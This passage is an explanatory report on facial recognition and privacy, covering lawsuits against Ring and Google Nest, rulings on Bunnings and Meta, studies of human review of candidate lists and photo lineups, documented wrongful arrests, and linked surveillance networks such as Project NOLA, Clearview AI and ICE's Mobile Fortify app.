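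Virginia has no equivalent of the Illinois law, so Sigwalt's original complaint made more general claims. He sued under Virginia's consumer protection law, a law against exploiting a person's name or picture for trade, and a law against using a computer to examine identifying information without authority. He also claimed intrusion upon seclusion, a common-law wrong that requires a highly offensive invasion of privacy. He valued each person's face data at between $20 and $134. That range is based on what companies save through fraud prevention and more efficient operations, so it is weak evidence of what a visitor has lost.

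Amazon and Ring have asked the court to dismiss the case. *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (Kimery, 2026) reports two of their arguments: the plaintiffs have not shown that the feature processed their own faces, and they cannot use broad state laws to create biometric claims that legislators never authorised.

The argument about the plaintiffs' faces has some force, since a court normally needs a plaintiff who was personally affected, and many Ring cameras have the feature switched off. Yet the camera's owner and Amazon hold the evidence. Someone who visited relatives could ask to look through their library, but a passer-by can't do that with a stranger's camera and could normally demand Amazon's records only after the case had survived the motion to dismiss. Sigwalt's lawyers also say that Amazon's records can identify the members of the class,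 which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's statement to EFF that it can't trace a person across cameras.

Amazon's argument about legislators looks stronger in Virginia. The state's Consumer Data Protection Act requires consent for sensitive data, and Sigwalt relies on it, but the Act leaves enforcement to the attorney general and expressly provides no basis for private lawsuits. Its definition of biometric data excludes video recordings and data generated from them, which on a plain reading would exclude a template computed from doorbell footage. It also does not protect people acting in an employment context, such as a courier at work. EFF warned in November 2025 that Ring faced huge legal risks in states that require opt-in consent, but in Virginia, at least, that risk comes mainly from the attorney general.

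Google faces three similar suits in California. Eight Virginia residents filed the first, *Fennessy*, on 29 June. Barbara Trevino, who walks past Nest cameras in her Glendale neighbourhood, filed the second two days later, relying partly on the right to privacy in California's constitution. The third, *Miller*, followed on 17 July. Judge Edward Davila combined them on 4 September as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*, according to *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026).

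The plaintiffs argue that an owner's decision to turn on recognition can't count as a bystander's consent. They also say that Google built the system so that bystanders can hardly find out which cameras scanned them. In *Miller*, the plaintiff adds that Google has no means of excluding children and does not disclose how long it keeps unfamiliar faces. Google bars account holders under 13 in the United States from managing a face library, but a neighbour's library can still include the face of a child under 13.

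Google can respond that it tells owners to obey the law and that newer cameras keep the data on the device. If the court accepts that Google never receives the templates from those cameras, the plaintiffs will find it harder to show that the company, rather than its customers, intruded on them. Google's defence is weaker for older cameras because it can't make the same argument about where their data is kept.

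Both sets of plaintiffs emphasize that the feature is not available in Illinois. Its absence shows that the companies can turn recognition off by location and that they take the Illinois law seriously. But a company can reasonably avoid a state with a strict law without conceding that the same conduct is illegal elsewhere.

Neither dispute is close to a final ruling. SmarterArticles reported in early November that no court had certified a class or found either company liable, and that Google's response to the combined complaint was due on 1 December. The figure of more than $5 million in both disputes is the federal court minimum for this kind of class action, not an estimate of what the companies might pay.

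### Four milliseconds in a hardware shop

An Australian dispute has tested whether comparing a stranger's face with the library still counts as collecting their data if the camera deletes the template at once instead of keeping it for 30 days.

Between 2018 and 2021, the hardware chain Bunnings used face recognition in more than 60 stores in Victoria and New South Wales. The system checked every customer's face against a list of people the company linked to theft, violence or threats. If a customer didn't match anyone on the list, the system deleted their face data, which Bunnings said took 4.17 milliseconds. The company argued that it had not collected these customers' information.

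Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, disagreed. In November 2024 she announced her finding that Bunnings had collected sensitive information from probably hundreds of thousands of people without consent and without properly telling them. Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to reconsider.

In February 2026, the tribunal agreed with Kind that the processing, however brief, counted as collection. But it found that Bunnings had been entitled to do it without consent, for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting staff and customers from violence. It upheld the findings that the company had not told customers enough, had left the practice out of its privacy policy and had not properly assessed the risks beforehand.

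In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a US appeals court ruled against Clayton Zellmer, who did not use Facebook but appeared in photographs his friends had posted there. Facebook's software turned each face into a string of numbers, compared it with the templates of users who had allowed face recognition, and did not keep the string if it found no match. The court held that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act protects people whether or not they use a company's service. But it found that the numbers could not identify a non-user and so were not biometric identifiers under the Act.

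The appeal court's decisions on federal law bind the federal courts hearing the Ring and Nest cases, but its reading of an Illinois statute does not decide what Virginia or California law means. The facts also differ from those in *Zellmer*, because Ring keeps an unnamed template so that it can recognise the same person again, and the owner can add a name at any time. Amazon could rely more on *Zellmer* if it discarded unmatched faces immediately.

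Bunnings' success does not easily extend to doorbells either. The company had evidence of violence against its staff and a list it had compiled to address it. In September 2025 Kind ruled against Kmart, another retailer, which had scanned everyone entering 28 stores to detect refund fraud. She considered the intrusion out of proportion to the benefit. Telling an owner that a friend has arrived is a weaker reason for scanning faces than detecting fraud.

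### Security at the door and the chance to refuse

Householders have a serious interest in knowing who comes to their door, but face recognition may add little security to a camera that already records. Ryneš's camera had no face recognition, and its recording still helped police to find two suspects. A burglar is seldom among an owner's 50 familiar faces, so the feature will usually report the burglar as an unfamiliar person. Ring's letter to Markey stresses a different benefit, fewer notifications about people who come and go frequently.

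Face recognition improves security more for some camera owners than for others. A woman with a court order against a former partner may want an immediate warning when he approaches, but he is unlikely to agree to be enrolled. A rule that always required consent would prevent that warning. An exception for documented threats could allow it without letting every household enroll couriers without their consent. The Australian tribunal similarly accepted a limited purpose for Bunnings' use of face recognition.

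The weight given to a bystander's interests depends on how easily they can avoid the camera. A guest can decline an invitation, and a neighbour may be able to cross the road, but couriers, carers and meter readers have to come within range to do their jobs. They also pass the most cameras, so leaving consent and deletion to each household places the greatest burden on them.

Ring could reduce the burden and keep the feature by enrolling only people who accept an invitation on their own phone, and deleting every other template as soon as the comparison fails. Chris would still appear by name, and the owner would still get a "Person" alert and a video of anyone else. The owner would lose the library of unnamed faces, and so could no longer use it to find every earlier visit by the same stranger. Under the European guidelines, even this design would need the stranger's consent, because the software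 would still have to measure a face to determine that it was not Chris's.

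## Human review and wrongful accusations after a match

Human review can protect an innocent person before anyone acts on a false match, but only if the reviewer can recognise that the match is wrong. This tends to be difficult because the software selects people who look alike. Police forces and suppliers often cite human review in response to worries about false matches.

### Lists that always name someone

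An investigator's search commonly returns a fixed number of entries, whatever their scores, while a watchlist camera alerts only above a threshold. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) point out that an investigator's search therefore always ranks someone first, even if the right person is not in the gallery.

Suppose a detective searches with a picture of a shoplifter and asks for the top four entries. The scores are invented.

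| Place | Shoplifter is in the gallery | Shoplifter is not in the gallery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shoplifter, 0.74 | Person A, 0.41 |
| 2 | Person A, 0.41 | Person B, 0.39 |
| 3 | Person B, 0.39 | Person C, 0.38 |
| 4 | Person C, 0.38 | Person D, 0.36 |

With a threshold of 0.60, the search would return the shoplifter in one case and nobody in the other. The fixed list contains four people in both cases, and Person A moves up to first place when the shoplifter is absent.

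A careful detective might notice that 0.41 is a low score. But if the picture were blurred, the shoplifter's own score might also be about 0.41, and a threshold of 0.60 would discard the true match. This gives investigators a reason to prefer fixed lists, which leave the decision to a person.

### How well people choose from a list

In 2015 David White and colleagues tested people on lists from software that screens passport applications. Participants compared a photograph with the eight most similar from a gallery of more than a million, and either picked out the same person or decided that nobody matched. Students made errors on about half of the lists of adults, and passport officers who used the software at work did no better. Specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. The specialists were right roughly 70 percent of the time, according to Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues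 (2026) in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*.

The software in that test predated deep neural networks, but better algorithms may not make the reviewer's job easier. Argueta and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which newer software produced lists with more convincing lookalikes. Examiners made more mistakes with these lists, whether or not the right person was on them. In another experiment, with lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces, longer lists led examiners to pick the wrong person more often and the right person less often.

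Passport photographs are also much clearer than most camera footage. Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025), in *Peepers & Pixels*, showed 100 untrained students and university employees 320 pairs of men's faces. Each pair had a clear police photograph and a second one reduced to between 5 and 30 pixels from pupil to pupil. Half the pairs showed the same man. The researchers chose difficult pairs, like those a search would put on a candidate list, and gave participants 15 seconds for each. They also ran the pairs through an ArcFace network.

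| Pixels between the pupils | People's correct answers | People's average certainty | ArcFace's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The street camera in the earlier example would record about 10 pixels between the pupils of someone 10 metres away. At that resolution people were right about half the time, yet were almost as certain as they were with pictures three times as sharp. (The result for 5 pixels does not mean that they did worse than guessing, because "Unsure" seems to have counted as an error.)

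At 10 pixels or more, a participant who overruled the software would usually have been wrong. The software may be less reliable when it picks the top candidate from a gallery of millions, because far more wrong people could score highly.

Training helps, but it can't restore detail the camera didn't record. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier test in which forensic experts correctly judged 94 to 99 percent of the clearest surveillance pictures and only 45 to 54 percent of the poorest. Combining the independent judgements of several reviewers also improves accuracy considerably, but Merino and colleagues found no evidence that police do this.

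A reviewer who knows which face the software chose is not judging the match independently. The Federation of American Scientists warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much, and notes that people often struggle with the same faces as the software. Reviewers can still catch mistakes by checking details the face network ignores, such as height or tattoos. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering both arms, unlike the man in the picture.

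### A lineup built around a lookalike

Police often follow a face search with a photo lineup. A witness sees the suspect's picture among several "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent. In a fair lineup of six, a witness who guesses has a one in six chance of picking the suspect, so picking the suspect counts as evidence.

This reasoning works best when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to appearance, such as a fingerprint. A face search selects a suspect for looking like the culprit, so even an innocent suspect is likely to resemble the culprit more than the fillers in the lineup do. A witness who picks that suspect may only be confirming the resemblance that the software already measured.

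Argueta and colleagues tested this with 104 students. Each student first studied a "culprit" by sorting eight photographs into those that showed him and those that did not, which took between one and five minutes. After a short break, they viewed a lineup of six photographs, one at a time. One photograph showed either the culprit or the most similar other man that an ArcFace search had found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. The other five were fillers, which stayed the same for each culprit.

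| Suspect in the lineup | Participant chose the suspect | Chose a filler | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Closest lookalike from 500 pictures | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Closest lookalike from 5,000 | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Closest lookalike from 24,000 | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

When the culprit was absent and a participant picked somebody anyway, the innocent suspect should have received about one in six choices. He received one in five with the two smaller galleries and one in three with the largest.

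These rates give a rough idea of how little such a lineup proves. Suppose police hold 200 lineups after searches of the largest gallery, and half of the suspects are guilty. Witnesses would pick about 55 guilty suspects and 20 innocent ones, so more than a quarter of the people they identified would be innocent. If only one suspect in ten were guilty, witnesses would pick about 11 guilty suspects and 36 innocent ones.

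The experiment is less conclusive about why results were so much worse with the largest gallery, because something other than size may have contributed. That gallery's pictures came from a later version of the photograph collection, and the lookalikes' similarity to the culprit rose more than twice as much between 5,000 and 24,000 pictures as between 500 and 5,000. The experiment also used only eight culprits, all Black men. But real galleries can be far larger, and real witnesses may see a culprit for only a few seconds.

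Argueta and colleagues also report that the largest gallery made participants more confident in their wrong choices. The evidence for this is weak. Average confidence was 6.2 out of 10 for the largest gallery, 5.4 for the middle one and 5.8 for the smallest, and only the difference between the largest and middle galleries was statistically significant. The averages also include people who chose a filler.

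### Three arrests

The failure in Robert Williams's case began when an analyst chose him from a list of candidates. A camera in a Detroit shop had recorded a thief, and the analyst, from the Michigan State Police, used a picture from the recording to search about 49 million driving licence, identity card and arrest photographs. According to Merino and colleagues, the analyst rated the picture's quality as poor but searched with it anyway. Two algorithms each returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams came ninth on one list and did not appear on the other. His current licence photograph was also among those searched but appeared on neither list. The analyst chose Williams because several of his features seemed consistent with the picture.

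Detroit police then showed a photo lineup to someone who worked for the shop's insurer. This person had seen the thief only in the video, so the lineup was another comparison with the same poor pictures. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 without investigating his alibi. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the city's police chief at the time called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

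Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019 without waiting for the results of DNA and fingerprint analysis. Those results would have pointed to someone else, according to *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, by Yu and Wessler of the ACLU.

In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a faulty photo lineup. They had run a face recognition search with a picture from surveillance video of the carjacking, and the software returned an old arrest photograph of her. For the lineup they used an old driving licence photograph, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and the victim had not described a pregnant woman. Police held her for 11 hours. Prosecutors eventually dropped the case, and she later lost a lawsuit against the Detroit police.

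### How many people police have wrongly arrested

The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. In April, Yu and Wessler named fourteen people who had been wrongfully arrested, all by August 2025. The counts differ because the two sources compiled different lists.

At least two more people now belong on the ACLU's list, bringing the total to at least sixteen. Argueta and colleagues cite the case of Jalil Richardson, and ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque.

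The true number of wrongful accusations is unknown, partly because a defendant may never learn that police used face recognition. Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent the suspect's picture to a private mailing list, where somebody ran a face search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county about the software, but told two other forces only that the suspect had been "recognized". Police did not tell the court about the search when they applied for a warrant. She was arrested in 2021, but the ACLU published its account only in 2026.

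Most of the sixteen known victims are Black, which fits the higher false match rates that many algorithms have for Black people. But the known cases are too few and too dependent on publicity to measure the difference in risk or the overall error rate. Sixteen is a small number compared with the 2,878 arrests that New York police alone made after face searches in their first five years using the technology, but nobody knows how many of those arrests were mistakes.

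### Rite Aid's alerts

In a shop, the person checking a match may be an assistant with a customer in front of them. Rite Aid, the American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020. It built a gallery of people it suspected of shoplifting and other offences, often using poor-quality pictures from security cameras or phones. When the system matched a customer to someone in the gallery, it alerted the store's employees.

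After a match, employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. The FTC's 2023 complaint alleged thousands of false matches, including some between customers and people enrolled thousands of miles away, and some from enrollments that triggered alerts at dozens of stores across the country.

Alerts for the same shoplifter in dozens of distant stores are an obvious sign of a bad gallery picture. Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking false alerts, so it could easily miss this pattern. The Federation of American Scientists says the company also did not test the system's accuracy, enforce picture-quality standards or properly train the employees who received alerts. Rite Aid used the system mainly in stores in non-white neighbourhoods, which increased the harm to people who already faced a higher risk of false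 matches.

In December 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. The ban protected Rite Aid's customers, but other retailers could go on using similar systems.

A private company's match can also lead to an arrest. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 after a casino's system matched him with someone else. Burt (2026) reports in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have taken up his case.

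### Evidence that does not depend on the face

Police departments commonly tell officers to treat a face match only as a lead. One commentator quoted by the Federation of American Scientists argued that a simple policy requiring further confirmation would probably prevent most of the harm. The policy's effect depends on what counts as confirmation.

New York's police have such a policy, yet they arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a victim picked him from a lineup. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described. Wessler (2024) argues in *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* that extra steps can make matters worse. The lineup experiment supports him when the extra step is another judgement of the same resemblance. Phone location records, fingerprints or a bank receipt would be a better check because an innocent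 lookalike is unlikely to match those too.

Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams bars police from requesting an arrest warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup. Police also need independent evidence linking someone to the crime before they put that person in a lineup. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 has a similar rule for lineups. The three Detroit arrests on the ACLU's list of wrongful arrests all happened before the settlement, but two years without a known case is weak evidence that the rules work.

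Under these rules, police may have to let a guilty person go if a blurred video is the only evidence. But they can still use the match to decide where to look for other evidence. In several of the known cases, a basic check would have been enough to clear the accused. Angela Lipps spent nearly six months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, reports her allegation that police had no corroborating evidence.

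Courts may make corroboration a constitutional requirement. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, ruling that police may not arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also declined, at this stage, to grant the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided what happened. Osorio alleges in the complaint that the department's own policy already treated face matches only as leads.

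### Disclosure, records and picture quality

A judge can assess a match properly only if the police disclose it. In Osorio's case, the judge saw "good reason" to think that a court would have refused the warrant if the detective had fully explained how he identified his suspect. Maryland now requires police to notify the defence when they have used face recognition. A defence lawyer who has the candidate list, the scores and the original picture could point out that the client ranked ninth, or that another algorithm did not return the client. Such a rule may be less effective when an outsider runs the search, as in Kimberlee Williams's case, and the police know little about it.

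Records of every search would help to find mistakes and make it possible to calculate how often leads are wrong. New York's face recognition unit records its searches and results. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that police also publish how many searches they run, how many lead to arrests and how many identifications prove false. Keeping these records does little to help someone already in jail unless a lawyer or auditor reads them.

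Requiring a minimum picture quality would prevent some of the worst searches. According to American forensic guidance, systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and 64 may be enough only in ideal conditions. Strictly requiring that many would exclude pictures from the street camera in the earlier example even at five metres, where it records only about 20 pixels between the eyes. Police would lose many useful leads along with the bad ones.

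Officers can also get around a quality rule by searching with a picture of someone else. One detective had a surveillance picture that was too poor to produce a result, and thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson. He or she searched with a picture of Harrelson instead, which would presumably have passed any quality test.

### Estimating whether the person is in the gallery

Researchers have recently tried to tell investigators when the person they are searching for is probably not in the gallery, which a fixed list of candidates does not show. Bhatta and colleagues check where the other photographs of the top-ranked person fall in the results. If the match is right, these should also rank near the top. A wrong match may have come first because of a similar expression or beard in one photograph, and the person's other photographs will often rank much lower.

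They trained a small neural network to judge these rankings. In a test on police photographs of Black men, it correctly decided whether the person was enrolled 97.7 percent of the time with clear pictures and 93.3 percent with low-resolution ones. An ordinary score threshold was right about 71 percent of the time in both cases, but that threshold was strict, and a better-chosen one might have done better.

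Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, instead compare the answers of ten networks trained from different starting points. The method accepts a result only if all ten put the same person first. In a gallery with one photograph of each of 12,926 men, it gave these results:

| Picture used for the search | Enrolled men accepted | Men not enrolled correctly rejected |
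|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99.9% | 94.3% |
| About 6 pixels between the pupils | 78.1% | 96.4% |
| About 5 pixels between the pupils | 27.7% | 98.1% |

When all ten networks agreed in a search for an enrolled man, they named the right person at least 97 percent of the time, even with the poorest pictures. That figure excludes searches for people who are not in the gallery. If police ran 1,000 searches with such pictures and only 100 were for enrolled people, the networks would agree in about 28 of those 100 searches and about 17 of the other 900. More than a third of the unanimous results would therefore name an innocent person.

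Robert Williams's search showed similar warning signs. His current photograph was missing from both lists, and only one of the two algorithms returned him. But that algorithm ranked him ninth, and both methods assess the person ranked first, so neither applies directly to his case.

Neither method has been shown to work on a police gallery of millions. Both teams mostly blurred or shrank good photographs instead of using real surveillance images, which may also be badly lit or show the head turned. Pangelinan and colleagues tested only Black men, and their ten networks shared the same design and training data. They warn that a much larger gallery could contain one lookalike close enough to come first in all ten searches.

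## Linking cameras into a surveillance system

Linked cameras can harm people even when every match is correct, because together the matches record where a person has been. This harm differs from wrongful arrest, which usually begins with a match to the wrong person.

### One name for a week of sightings

Suppose an organisation runs several cameras and saves a template, place and time for each face in a log. In this invented log, each template has two numbers instead of 512, and the software treats two faces as the same person if the cosine between their templates is at least 0.95.

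| Time | Camera | Template | Name | Similarity to Saturday's template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:12 | Doorbell in Elm Road | (0.71, 0.71) | none | 0.99 |
| Monday 08:31 | Railway station | (0.47, 0.88) | none | 0.99 |
| Tuesday 14:05 | Pharmacy | (0.98, 0.17) | none | 0.73 |
| Wednesday 17:50 | Clinic | (0.53, 0.85) | none | 1.00 |
| Thursday 19:30 | Union meeting hall | (0.75, 0.66) | none | 0.98 |
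| Saturday 11:20 | Doorbell in Mill Lane | (0.60, 0.80) | Chris | |

The log contains no names until Saturday, when a householder labels a visitor "Chris" and the software compares his template with the five earlier rows. Four score above 0.95, and the fifth, from the pharmacy, was someone else. The organisation now knows that Chris went to a clinic on Wednesday and a union meeting on Thursday, although nobody running those cameras knew who he was at the time.

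Even without the label, anyone who knew a few of the places Chris visited, and when, could probably pick out his row of sightings in the log. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied the phone location records of 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them.

Reconstructing his week depends on four conditions:

| Linking needs | How to remove it | What could restore it |
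|---|---|---|
| Templates that can be compared | Use a different network, or a different secret rotation, for each camera owner | Stored photographs, from which software can compute new templates |
| Records that last | Delete each template as soon as the comparison fails | Nothing for past sightings, though a watchlist could still follow Chris from now on |
| Access to several cameras' records | Keep each owner's records apart, under separate keys | A merger, a contract or a court order |
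| A reason to search | Forbid searches without, for example, a warrant | A change in the rules, or staff who ignore them |

The search is impossible if any one of these is removed. Deleting the data is the hardest step to reverse. A rule limiting the reasons for a search is the easiest to reverse, because the data remain when the rule changes.

### How better accuracy changes the argument

A city with 1,000 linked cameras that each record 5,000 faces a day would log 150 million face templates in 30 days. The log would take up about 300 GB, which would fit on a laptop, and 300 of the templates would be of Chris.

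At a false match rate of one in a million, a search for Chris would also return about 150 sightings of other people. These would make up a third of the results, so an investigator could not rely on any single sighting. At one in five billion, roughly the rate implied by the Metropolitan Police's alert figures, the expected number of wrong sightings is 0.03.

A supplier can use good test results to answer the objection that face recognition leads to false accusations. But greater accuracy strengthens the objection that the system can follow anyone, because it makes the log a more dependable record of where people go.

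### Doorbells and police requests

Ring has the cameras for such a log, but Amazon told EFF that it could not trace a face across them and had not discussed the idea with police.

This describes how Ring has arranged its data. Ring computes the templates on its own servers, and if it uses one neural network for all customers, templates from different customers can in principle be compared. Amazon lists "database isolation" among its protections, so the missing condition for linking the cameras seems to be shared access to the templates, which a company can allow.

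Ring's Search Party feature already searches many owners' cameras for lost dogs. An advertisement for it during the Super Bowl in February 2026 led many viewers to ask whether it would be used on people. EFF warned that Ring could combine it with face recognition. Days later, Ring cancelled a planned link with Flock Safety, which runs licence plate cameras for police across the United States (Associated Press, *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm is a bad idea*, 2026). Ring said the reason was the time and resources the work would take. The link never went live, and Flock received no Ring videos.

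According to Ring, 2,723 police departments and 626 fire departments use its Neighbors Public Safety Service, which lets agencies communicate with people in Ring's Neighbors app. Ring says it shares no biometric data through the service and has no means of giving police a live view, so the police figure should not be read as the number of departments that can watch residents' cameras.

Police can still link the cameras by collecting their recordings. Under a programme called Community Requests, they ask residents near an incident for footage, and each owner decides whether to share it. The police supplier Axon handles the footage. A department with clips from twenty doorbells can run them all through one face recognition network, so the separation between Ring's customers no longer prevents it from matching faces across their cameras. *Flock is catching flak* (Anderson, 2026) describes software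 for police "real-time crime centers" that pools large amounts of data from different sources, which makes it easier to combine footage in this way.

A new encryption scheme will also limit police access to Ring videos. In August 2026 Ring announced that it would begin deleting its own copy of each customer's video keys after 24 hours. During those 24 hours, its servers can unlock the keys inside a sealed part of the hardware to run features the customer has switched on. After that, Ring can process a video only if the customer's app sends the key back, according to Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026). The rollout began in September and will eventually cover all customers by default. For customers who have it, police with a warrant will get basic account information and video files that Ring can't decrypt, as Gizmodo reported in *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It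 Harder for Police*.

In *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page urging Americans to turn off their Ring cameras at Halloween, Fight for the Future calls the change a victory but still objects to Ring's face recognition and its work with Axon. The objection has some basis, because the scheme protects recorded video, while Familiar Faces needs stored face profiles that the servers can still read. Owners can also still hand over any clip they choose. The neighbourhood app spread to Britain in October 2026, and Sampson (2026), in *When neighbourhood watch becomes a biometric surveillance network*, asks whether community watch groups could become extensions of police surveillance.

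### Project NOLA's live alerts

In New Orleans, a private non-profit called Project NOLA has linked cameras to a watchlist. Founded by Bryan Lagarde, a former police officer, it collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on homes, bars, churches and other private property. About 200 of them, mostly in and around the French Quarter, can run live face recognition.

NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) describes how the system compares passing faces with "hot lists" of about 250 people and alerts staff to a match with a computer voice. Some of the people on the lists are wanted by the authorities. Lagarde adds others on his own initiative because he believes they are involved in serious crime. On busy days there are hundreds of hits.

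Project NOLA's hit count is strikingly high for so short a watchlist. The Metropolitan Police's six-hour session in Ilford produced 12 alerts with a watchlist of 16,843. Either the New Orleans cameras are repeatedly picking up the same few people, which amounts to tracking them around the city, or many of the hits are false. The hit count alone isn't enough to tell which.

The New Orleans City Council banned face recognition in 2020, a month after The Lens revealed that police were using it despite years of denials (*New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*). In 2022 the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request searches in violent crime investigations, according to Police Magazine (2022). Lagarde added live recognition to his network the same year, and officers began receiving alerts that the new rules did not provide for.

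Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick stopped the alerts in April 2025 because they might be illegal. Police still used the network's cameras the next month to search for ten escaped prisoners, as ASIS International noted in *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. A proposed ordinance would have permitted live recognition, but its sponsor withdrew it in August. Axios reported in *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) that matches were still going to state police and federal agencies. By December, Lagarde was also sending the city's police what he called "unsolicited" tips about people he knew they were looking for.

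Lagarde argues that his network is more accountable than a government system because the people who host the cameras can unplug them. This gives a bar owner some control, but people walking past the bar have none, and hosts have no say over who is on the hot lists. Kirkpatrick, who wants the city to run its own system, told NPR, "You cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise." The ACLU of Louisiana fears that federal or state authorities would take over a city system.

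*“AI-Powered” Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know* (Current Affairs) reports that the network was still growing in August 2026, with hosting fees starting at $20 a month. At the end of that month, the city decided not to apply for a federal grant for high-tech policing. *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that the grant required cities to help with deportations.

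### A gallery made from the web

A log of faces identifies people only if it links the faces to names. In the invented example, a householder supplied the name. A police force can compare faces with its arrest photographs. Clearview AI, an American company, built a much larger collection by copying pictures from social media, news sites and other public web pages.

Clearview's software computes a template for each face it finds and keeps a link to the page the picture came from. An investigator uploads a photograph and gets back similar faces with their links, which often lead to a name, an employer or friends. A picture on a friend's page is enough to identify someone who has never been arrested or had an account with Clearview. The company claims to have more than 70 billion face images. The Federation of American Scientists thinks they serve mainly as a gallery of images to search, since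 training on so many would cost a lot and add little.

Most of Clearview's customers are police and other government agencies, partly because of a lawsuit the ACLU brought under Illinois's biometric privacy law. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a separate class settlement that gives the people in the database a 23 percent stake, then worth about $52 million, in the company, so their compensation depends on how well the company does.

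European regulators have had less effect. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, after fines of €20 million each in Italy, Greece and France. The company has no office in the EU and disputes that European law applies to it. In Britain, a tribunal cancelled a £7.5 million fine in 2023, ruling that the ICO had no power over services to foreign police. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025 and sent the case back.

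US agencies have bought access to Clearview's existing gallery of faces for a wider range of purposes. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used Clearview largely to identify victims and offenders in child abuse cases. In September 2025, 404 Media reported that a new ICE contract, worth up to $9.2 million, also covered assaults on officers. In February 2026, Wired reported that Customs and Border Protection had bought access for "tactical targeting".

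### Phones and glasses

A fixed camera records people who pass it. With a phone, an agent can choose whom to identify.

ICE and Customs and Border Protection use an app called Mobile Fortify. An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases and returns biographical details and any deportation order. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that the app has misidentified people and that agents have used it on American citizens.

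Early in 2026 the government sent thousands of immigration agents to Minnesota. Minneapolis estimates that they made 4,000 arrests. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026), in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, write that the app was integral to the operation and helped extend it to both immigrants and citizens. The article is an opinion piece, and the number of arrests doesn't show how many began with a scan.

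The next step is to give local police similar power. An internal government document that Cox obtained describes a second app that could go to more than a thousand local agencies, with a gallery of hundreds of millions of images. Some agencies already had access by June 2026 (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). Nate Wessler of the ACLU says that the system keeps data for 15 years. If it stores the time and place of each scan, every use of the app adds a row to a log like the one that includes Chris. In February 2026, Senator Markey and other Democrats introduced a bill to bar both federal agencies from using face recognition.

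Smart glasses could let anyone identify strangers by their faces. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected a pair of Meta's camera glasses to a computer that ran each face through PimEyes, a public face search engine. A language model picked a likely name from the web pages PimEyes returned, and other sites supplied an address. The students used products anyone could buy, demonstrated the system on strangers, and did not release their code.

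Meta's glasses did not identify people on their own. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to add face recognition, possibly within the year, under the internal name "Name Tag". It was considering limits, such as recognising only the wearer's contacts or only people with public accounts on its services, though public accounts would include a great many strangers. Bystanders may be less likely to notice the small light on a pair of glasses than a doorbell or a camera on a pole.

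### A protester in the Moscow metro

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed opposition activist, holding a banner. Police found pictures of this on social media and identified him. A few days later they stopped him in the metro. A court fined him for failing to give notice of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly assembled object".

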